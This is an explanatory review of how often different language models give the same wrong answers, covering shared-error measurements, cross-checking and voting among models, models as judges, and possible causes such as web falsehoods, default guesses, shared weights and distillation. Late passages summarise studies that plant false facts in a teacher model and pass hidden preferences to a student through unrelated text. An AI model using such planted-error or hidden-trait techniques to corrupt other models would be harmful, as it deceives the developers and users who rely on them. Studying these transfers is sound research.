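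The true rate at which answers agree in meaning could be several times Li's figure. If the rule detects only one in three real matches on single-fact questions, a measured 3.3% would correspond to about 10%. Comparing the existing answers by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did for repeated answers from one model, would determine the true rate without any new questions.

### Pairs that agree more than the average

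The rate also varies widely between pairs of models. Among roughly 14,000 pairs from different vendors, Li lists a small number that failed at least 10 of the same questions and gave the same wrong answer to at least 20% of them. Many of these pairs matched only two or three times, and with so many pairs some will reach 20% by luck. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 21 questions that both failed. If each question had a 2% chance of a match, far fewer than one in a million pairs would match on 8 of 21.

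Many pairs on the list include a model that abstains often, such as Llama 3.1 70B or Claude Opus 4.7. Small samples could explain this, since a pair with 10 shared failures needs only two matches to get onto the list. It could also be that these models tend to skip the researcher questions, which invite them to abstain, leaving questions with short answers, which can match. If so, the rates for these pairs may be closer to what a comparison limited to single facts would show. Breaking down the matches by question type would help to decide between these explanations.

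### Other open-ended measurements

Several other studies compare models' errors on open-ended tasks, but none measures quite the same thing as IKP. *HalluScore* reports how often pairs of models hallucinate on the same questions. The overlap reached 69.8% for two Qwen models and was often below 35% for pairs that included GPT-5. This shows that some questions are hard for many models, but two models can fail the same question with different answers. The overlap tends to be larger for models that hallucinate more, as one would expect even if their errors were unrelated.

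In a small example, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Matching wrong titles would have been surprising, because a title can take a huge number of forms.

Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% for a Qwen and a Llama model is higher than Li's average, even though it includes questions that Llama answered correctly. But it covers only errors that Qwen repeated every time, which may be the ones other models are most likely to share.

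Agreement can be much higher when the task suggests an answer. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to things that don't exist. Of the modules (named collections of code) that models invented, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items.

The paper also reports the Jaccard similarity between pairs of models, which is the number of invented names that both produced divided by the number that either produced. It averaged 0.44 for modules and 0.16 for other items. If two models each invented 100 names, a similarity of 0.44 would mean they shared about 61 names, and 0.16 would mean they shared about 28.

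These figures compare collections of invented names, not answers to questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't shared-error rates either. An item is also more likely to count as shared if the study includes more models. But the figures show that models can often invent the same thing without a list of options. Programmers tend to name code after what it does, so there are only a few obvious names for a module that does a particular job. There is no similar clue to a founding year, so low agreement in IKP may be typical of facts with many plausible answers, not of open-ended questions in general.

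### Checking one model against another

A person who doubts a model's answer might ask a second model. If the two models agree, the chance that they are right depends on the shared-error rate. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions about rare facts. Both are right on 20, only one is right on 30, and both are wrong on 50. The table shows how often a matching answer would be correct.

| Shared-error rate | Matching wrong answers | All matching answers | Share of matching answers that are correct |
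|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| 10% | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| 42% | 21 | 41 | 49% |
| 60% | 30 | 50 | 40% |

If models from different vendors agree on only 2% of their shared failures, a matching founding year is very likely to be right, even though each model is wrong more than half the time. At the rates found on the leaderboards, a match would be right no more than about half the time. Li's figure probably makes this check look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a person comparing two answers looks at their meaning, not their exact wording. A match is also less informative when there are few plausible answers. Agreement on the country of an obscure cape is weaker evidence than agreement on the founding year of an obscure town.

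The check often gives no clear result. In this example, a rate of 2% means the two models' answers differ on 79 of the 100 questions. The person then knows that at least one model is wrong, but not whether the other is right.

### Voting among many models

Asking more models and taking the most common answer can help only if their errors are spread out. Suppose six of 15 models know the answer to a four-option question and nine don't. If the nine split evenly among the three wrong options, each gets three votes and the correct answer wins with six. If all nine choose the same wrong option, that option wins nine to six.

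In the law test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The models averaged 75%, and the vote did better than 11 of them. But if 15 models with that average accuracy made their errors independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The vote fell short of this because the models tended to miss the same questions and to choose the same wrong option when they did.

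Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models access to legal sources, not from consensus. Their result counts against a simple vote that weights the weakest model's answer the same as the strongest's. A vote among the best few models, or one weighted by accuracy, might do better.

They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and describe the group as collectively knowing the answer. That figure alone can't show that one of the models knew each answer, even though they were not choosing at random. If 15 models chose at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

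When models answer open-ended questions about rare facts, their wrong answers are more likely to differ from one another, so even two or three matching answers may indicate the correct one. But if only one model in the group has learned the fact, its answer gets one vote, just like many of the wrong answers, and voting can't identify it.

### Models as judges of other models

Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers to the Helm questions as the answer key for all the others. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

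Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15. If their shared-error rate is 60%, they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15, and the judge marks all nine as correct. It also marks as wrong the five questions that only the weaker model got right. The weaker model's score is then 55 + 9, or 64, which is four points too high.

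Now suppose a stronger model answers 90 questions correctly. The judge gets 76 of those right and marks the stronger model wrong on the other 14. The stronger model and the judge both fail on only six questions, and the judge accepts about four of the stronger model's wrong answers there because they match its own. The stronger model therefore scores about 80 instead of 90, and its lead over the weaker model appears to be 16 points instead of 30.

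If the judge had no answer key and rarely shared errors with the models it graded, it would instead underrate both models in this example. At a shared-error rate of 2%, the weaker model would score about 55, which is 5 points too low, and the stronger one about 76, which is 14 points too low. This would happen mainly because the judge would mark correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. On very obscure questions, which few models can answer, it could mark nearly every correct answer wrong.

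Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure how much each judge misjudges each model. Giving the judge a reference answer for every question, as Li does in IKP, mostly avoids the problem, because the judge doesn't have to know the fact. The scores then depend on whether the reference answers are right.

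## Where shared wrong answers come from

GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from different companies, yet in IKP they gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 21 rare-fact questions that both failed. They may have learned the same false statement from the web, or they may both lack the fact and guess in the same way. One may have trained on the other's output, or both may have trained on a third model's output. They could also share weights, though that is unlikely for rival companies' main models. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of matches.

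### False statements on the web

A model that learns to predict text also learns the mistakes in it. TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, contains questions designed to elicit such mistakes. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes the test's targets as "imitative falsehoods", meaning myths and misconceptions in the training data, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis.

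Each TruthfulQA question has a list of correct answers and, unlike IKP questions, a list of known false ones. *CHORD* (2026) keeps the false list when grading, because a fluent and common answer may be the falsehood the question targets. The list would also help in comparing models, since it shows whether a wrong answer is the popular myth or something else.

TruthfulQA is less informative about current models because its questions have been public for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues. Its instructions for writing false answers about myths, such as ostriches burying their heads in the sand, set the number of negations and hedges in each answer.

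Falsehoods in training data should matter much more for popular myths than for rare facts, because two models can share a falsehood only if both learn it. Suppose a myth appears in thousands of documents, and each model has a 90% chance of learning it. If the chances are independent, both models learn it 81% of the time. Now suppose a single website wrongly dates Eliot, Maine, to 1790, and each model has a 2% chance of learning a statement that appears once. Under the same assumption, both learn it 0.04% of the time.

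A false date can spread further if other sites copy it. Wikidata is a likely source, since anyone can reuse its contents. IKP would tend to miss these errors because many of its reference answers also come from Wikidata. If two models learned a wrong founding year from sites that copied Wikidata, the grader would mark both correct unless Li had caught the mistake.

One way to test this explanation is to search the training data for the falsehood. *HALoGEN* (2025) did this for several kinds of hallucination. When models invented software packages, the names often turned up in pretraining data, in one case for about 72% of them. Some of these names may have been harmless there, such as the name of a programmer's private module. The paper also sampled 100 invented meetings between historical figures from each of three models. It checked whether both names appeared together in any document, and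 seldom found a basis for the meeting. So the share of errors with a source in the data depends heavily on the kind of question.

Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret because researchers can't search their training data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's wrong answers with those of Claude models on 46 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. To estimate how often the wrong answers would match by chance, it shuffled them while preserving how often each model chose each option. It concludes that confident errors are partly shared between the companies' models, but one comparison had only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. On at least one question, all four models chose D, but the answer key lists B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

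### Common default guesses

Models can also give the same wrong answer when their training data doesn't contain the false claim, if they fall back on the same guess. That guess should then recur across unrelated questions. For example, a model might say that many different towns were founded in 1800. Matches should be most common on questions with few plausible answers.

The best-documented default shared by several companies' models is a character name they use in fiction. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots often put a character with that name in their stories, usually as a lighthouse keeper, clockmaker or librarian. The software engineer Daniel May noticed that people began searching Google for the name only in late 2025.

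In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured how often language models repeat the same words and names in stories, and looked for the origin of this repetition. They ran five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on each of four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini and a small OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% contained the name "Elias", and 88% contained at least one of 11 stock words.

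OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could compare how often "Elias" appears in different places:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 |
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |

The name is rare in novels and on the web. It is more common in post-training stories, but about 46 times rarer there than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 stock words. The share was 3% in the ordinary fine-tuning examples, 8% in the preference data, which mark the better of two responses, and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably been trained on similar preference data. They speculate that post-training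 favours these stories because many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they did not test this.

The Elias Thorne case shows that models from different companies can have the same default, and that a default need not be the most common choice in the training data. It can't be used to measure how often models share factual errors, because a story's author can give a lighthouse keeper any name without being wrong.

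Invented software packages are closer to factual errors, because code that uses one implies that it exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared the package names that different models invented. On average, two models shared 22% of all the names that either invented. The highest overlap was 34%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. The comparison can't show whether these two models had training data in common or simply follow similar naming habits. Even two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shared only 18%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* suggests that gaps in the pretraining data may also cause shared inventions by leading different models into similar confusions.

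### What temperature zero reveals about defaults

Li ran IKP at temperature zero, which greatly affects how often default guesses match. Suppose two models have no information about Eliot except that it is an old New England town, and both give 1800 a probability of 10% and the same 90 other years 1% each. If each picks a year at random with those probabilities, their answers match 1.9% of the time (0.1² + 90 × 0.01²). At temperature zero, both always answer 1800, so they match every time.

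If wrong answers in IKP came only from shared expectations, models from different companies would nearly always agree. But their average shared-error rate was 2%, and even if the matching rule missed most answers that agreed in meaning, the true rate would be far below 100%. The models' most probable answers must therefore usually differ, which suggests that each guess depends on the model's own associations with the name. One model might link Eliot to its neighbour Kittery, and another to an unrelated Eliot.

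These differences may be small. Suppose one model's two most likely answers are 1790, with a probability of 3.1%, and 1820, with 3.0%, and another model has the two figures reversed. Their probabilities are almost identical, but at temperature zero the first model answers 1790 and the second answers 1820. Low agreement shows that the models' most likely answers differ, but not how much more likely those answers are than the alternatives. When two answers are nearly tied, even the same model may give different answers on different runs, because many providers don't guarantee identical output at temperature zero, as Li notes.

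### Shared weights

Companies often release several models built on the same weights, such as a standard version and one that reasons for longer. These models start with the same stored facts, mistakes and associations, so they should share errors of every kind, including arbitrary guesses. They should share fewer errors as further training changes the weights, and a new model trained from scratch should share far fewer with them.

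The table shows some of Li's comparisons within families, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Models | Same wrong answer / both wrong | Shared-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 23 of 41 | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with reasoning | 25 of 49 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | 10% |
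| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | 9% |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 4 of 48 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 14 of 334 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 1 of 48 | 2% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0 of 22 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0% |

Li takes a rate of at least 30% and a large overlap in correct answers as a sign of shared weights. Rates of 10–30% suggest further training on a common ancestor, and rates below 10% suggest that the company trained a new model. Anthropic describes Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, which supports Li's reading of that pair. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5.1 to 5.4 to check whether they are new models, as their low rates suggest.

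Many of the counts are too small for firm conclusions. With 8 matches out of 9, the true rate for Opus 4 and 4.1 could be little more than 50%. If the true rate for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were 20%, there would still be a 4% chance of no matches in 15 questions. With one fewer match, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro would fall into the lowest group.

Models known to be related can also have low rates. Li lists four such pairs with at least 10 shared failures, and three of them have rates below 10%. One of the three includes Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, whose post-training apparently changed the wording of its answers. In another, Nemotron Super 49B gave the same wrong answer as its parent, Llama 3.3 70B, on only 1 of 29 questions. So GPT-5.1 could have the same base as GPT-5, with a lot of further training.

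GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave different answers on 18 of their 41 shared failures. If they share weights, as Li believes, we can't expect the test to show close to 100% agreement even between two versions of one model. Longer reasoning may change some answers, and two-part answers about researchers rarely match exactly. The average agreement of 2% between vendors should therefore be compared with a practical maximum of perhaps 50%.

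Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording, and closely related models agree far more often on them. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama 3.2 model that can process images and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, or all but about four of roughly 3,100 questions. Separately trained models would almost certainly differ more, so shared weights seem the most likely explanation, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

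Gemma 3 4B and 12B differ in size, so neither is a lightly modified copy of the other, but Google released them together and probably trained them on much the same text. If false statements in that text caused most of their errors on rare facts, the two models should often give the same wrong answer, but they did so on 4% of the 334 questions that both failed. If all 159 researcher questions were among those 334, and none of the answers to them could match, the rate on the rest would still be only 8%. Small models learn few rarely stated claims, true or false, so this result is weaker evidence about the largest models.

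Shared weights can explain why two models make the same error, but not how the first model acquired it. That model may have learned a false statement, guessed arbitrarily, or copied the error from a teacher model.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each possible next word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people now use the word more loosely for training on a stronger model's outputs. Companies do this with their own models, and some train a large internal model mainly to help make other models.

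Companies also distill their rivals' models. A press report quoted by Willison (2026) says Anthropic told investors that distillation by other companies had accounted for 5–7% of its revenue before it cut the practice back. Willison estimates that even 5% would have been over half a billion dollars in one quarter. These figures show that distillation between companies is widespread, but they don't show which models it produced or whether the outputs contained rare facts.

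A student model that trains on a teacher model's wrong answer may learn it like any other statement. If so, the student should share wrong answers with the teacher on the topics that the teacher's text covers, and so should different students of the same teacher. A teacher can pass on an error only to models trained later. If companies mostly collect mathematics and code from a teacher, few of its guesses about founding years will reach the student.

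Whether a student acquires a teacher's stored facts can depend on the training objective. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used a teacher that had learned tables of four-digit numbers and compared two objectives:

**forward KL = Σ T(x) log (T(x) / S(x))**

**reverse KL = Σ S(x) log (S(x) / T(x))**

T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer x. Suppose the teacher gives the entry 8135 a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.01%. Using natural logarithms, this entry adds about 8.2 to forward KL, so training on forward KL strongly pushes the student towards it. The entry adds almost nothing to reverse KL, which weights each answer by the student's own probability. Training on reverse KL can therefore make the student less likely to give a number that has a low probability under the teacher, without training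 it towards the number it should give instead.

The results fit this reasoning. With reverse KL, a student based on Qwen3 4B followed the teacher's steps in the right format but got most of the looked-up numbers wrong, for example giving 0135 instead of 8135. With forward KL, it learned the entries. Neither objective distinguishes true entries from false ones, so forward KL should pass on a teacher's mistakes too.

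*ErrOPD* (2026) tested this by planting errors in the teacher. In one experiment, a teacher that listed item IDs replaced one of them with a fixed, invented string in 18.5% of its samples. With forward KL, the student learned to depart from the real ID at that point, but not to write the teacher's string. In this kind of training, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates each step, so the student is trained on the later part of the string only if it happens to write the earlier part first. The string was ten tokens long, and a much shorter error, such as a wrong founding year, might pass to the student more easily. A student trained directly on the teacher's text would not face this obstacle, because it would see the whole wrong answer.

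Some student models don't learn the errors they train on. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned models on reasoning that ended in wrong answers, then tested them on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen3 4B rose by 21.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 23.3 points it gained from correct examples. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen sharply. This result may not apply to rare facts, because a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but can't work out a fact such as a date.

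A teacher may also have no consistent error to pass on. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted factual questions by how confident a teacher model was and checked which answers another model had learned from ordinary pretraining. The other model had learned 67% of the facts in the teacher's most confident fifth and 5% in its least confident fifth. The facts a student lacks are therefore mostly ones the teacher is also unsure of. If the teacher dates Eliot to 1790 in one document and 1820 in another, the student has no single wrong year to learn.

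The student may instead learn to guess. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but wrongly afterwards. It found that a teacher's overconfidence can pass to the student, most often on questions that require recalling facts. This fits the high guessing rate of the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Two models could learn to guess from the same teacher and still give different wrong answers.

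Some research suggests that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through text that doesn't mention the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this transfer is fragile. In their experiments it depended on the settings of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Both papers concern traits such as preferences, so they give little reason to expect a fact such as a founding year to pass between models this way.

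### The outliers between vendors

ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each share unusually many errors with models from other companies. Li suspects distillation or synthetic data in both cases.

| Model | Compared with | Same wrong answer / both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | Llama 3 70B | 6 of 12 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o | 6 of 13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Mistral Small 24B | 6 of 15 |
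| ERNIE 4.5 | Qwen-Max | 5 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 nano | 7 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 of 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Grok 3 | 4 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 Max | 4 of 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | 4 of 13 |

Li would expect ERNIE's pattern from a model trained on a mixture of other models' outputs. Li thinks Llama 3.1 70B was more likely a source, because many developers used it to generate synthetic data in 2024 and 2025, so its mistakes could have entered many datasets without any company distilling it directly.

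These rows may not be independent evidence. ERNIE matched each of the four models on five or six questions, and these could be largely the same questions. The other models also match one another. Llama 3 70B shares three wrong answers with Qwen-Max and three with Mistral Small. A few questions that each have one wrong answer models are especially likely to give could produce this pattern without any distillation. Li warns that a single common hallucination can raise the rate for a pair, but doesn't list the questions that produced the matches.

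The release dates are also evidence against a simple version of the Llama explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, more than a year before Llama 3.1, so GPT-4 can't have learned from Llama 3.1's outputs. Llama 3.1 could instead have learned from text that GPT-4 wrote, or both could have learned from the same web pages. Llama 3.1 70B's rates may also be high partly because it abstains so often.

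Li suggests that similar web data or overlapping synthetic data could explain the matches between GPT-5 and Grok 4, and considers the sample too small to rule out such innocent causes. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 on 8 of 21 questions, but GPT-5 Pro, which probably has the same weights as GPT-5, matched it on only 5 of 24. A real connection between GPT-5 and Grok 4 should appear in both comparisons, so some of the difference is probably noise.

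### Experiments that could separate the sources

The boundaries between these sources are not always sharp. Stories about Elias Thorne have already spread to self-published books and fake news sites, according to 404 Media, and an invented founding year could spread in the same way. A later model that read it would be learning a false statement from the web, though the statement began as another model's guess. Still, some tests would give different results depending on where an error came from:

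| Test | False statement on the web | Common default guess | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the pretraining data for the subject with the wrong answer | Present | Usually absent | Absent, unless the data include text by the teacher |
| Ask about an invented but similar subject | Usually a different answer | Often the same answer | Usually a different answer |
| Compare the model before and after training on a teacher's outputs | Error already present | Often already present | Error appears afterwards |
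| Check a model trained before the teacher existed | Can have the error | Can have the error | Can have it only by coincidence |

OLMo 3 is a good candidate for the search because its pretraining and post-training data are open. Researchers could ask it the IKP questions, pick the wrong answers it shares with other companies' models, and look for documents that connect each question's subject with the wrong answer. Finding "1790" on a page about Eliot would not be enough, since the page might give 1790 as the date of a church. They would also need to run the same search for OLMo 3's wrong answers that no other model gives. If those turned up just as often, the matches would do little to explain why models share wrong answers.

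Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would show whether an error appeared before or during post-training. A base model may not answer a question directly, so researchers could have it complete the sentence "The town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in" and record the probability of each year. If the base model already ranks 1790 first, post-training did not create the error. Running this test on both models in a matching pair would show whether they agreed before post-training or only after it.

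Sampling each model repeatedly would help identify default guesses. If two models spread their answers over the same years in similar proportions, they have similar default guesses, even if their answers at temperature zero differ. If one almost always answers 1713 and the other 1820, each has its own strong association.

Researchers could separate the effect of shared data from that of shared weights by training two small models on the same text, with different random starting weights and document orders. A high shared-error rate on rare facts would mean that the data largely determine the wrong answers. If the rate were close to the Gemma pair's, that would mean chance differences in training matter more.

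To test whether models inherit errors, researchers could teach a teacher model false founding years for several hundred towns. They would then train one student model on text in which the teacher states those years, a second on the teacher's mathematics and code, and a third on text from a teacher without the false years. If only the first student repeated the false years, that would show that errors pass through explicit statements. If the second student also gave them more often than the third, companies could pass on factual errors through distillation even when the training text contains none.
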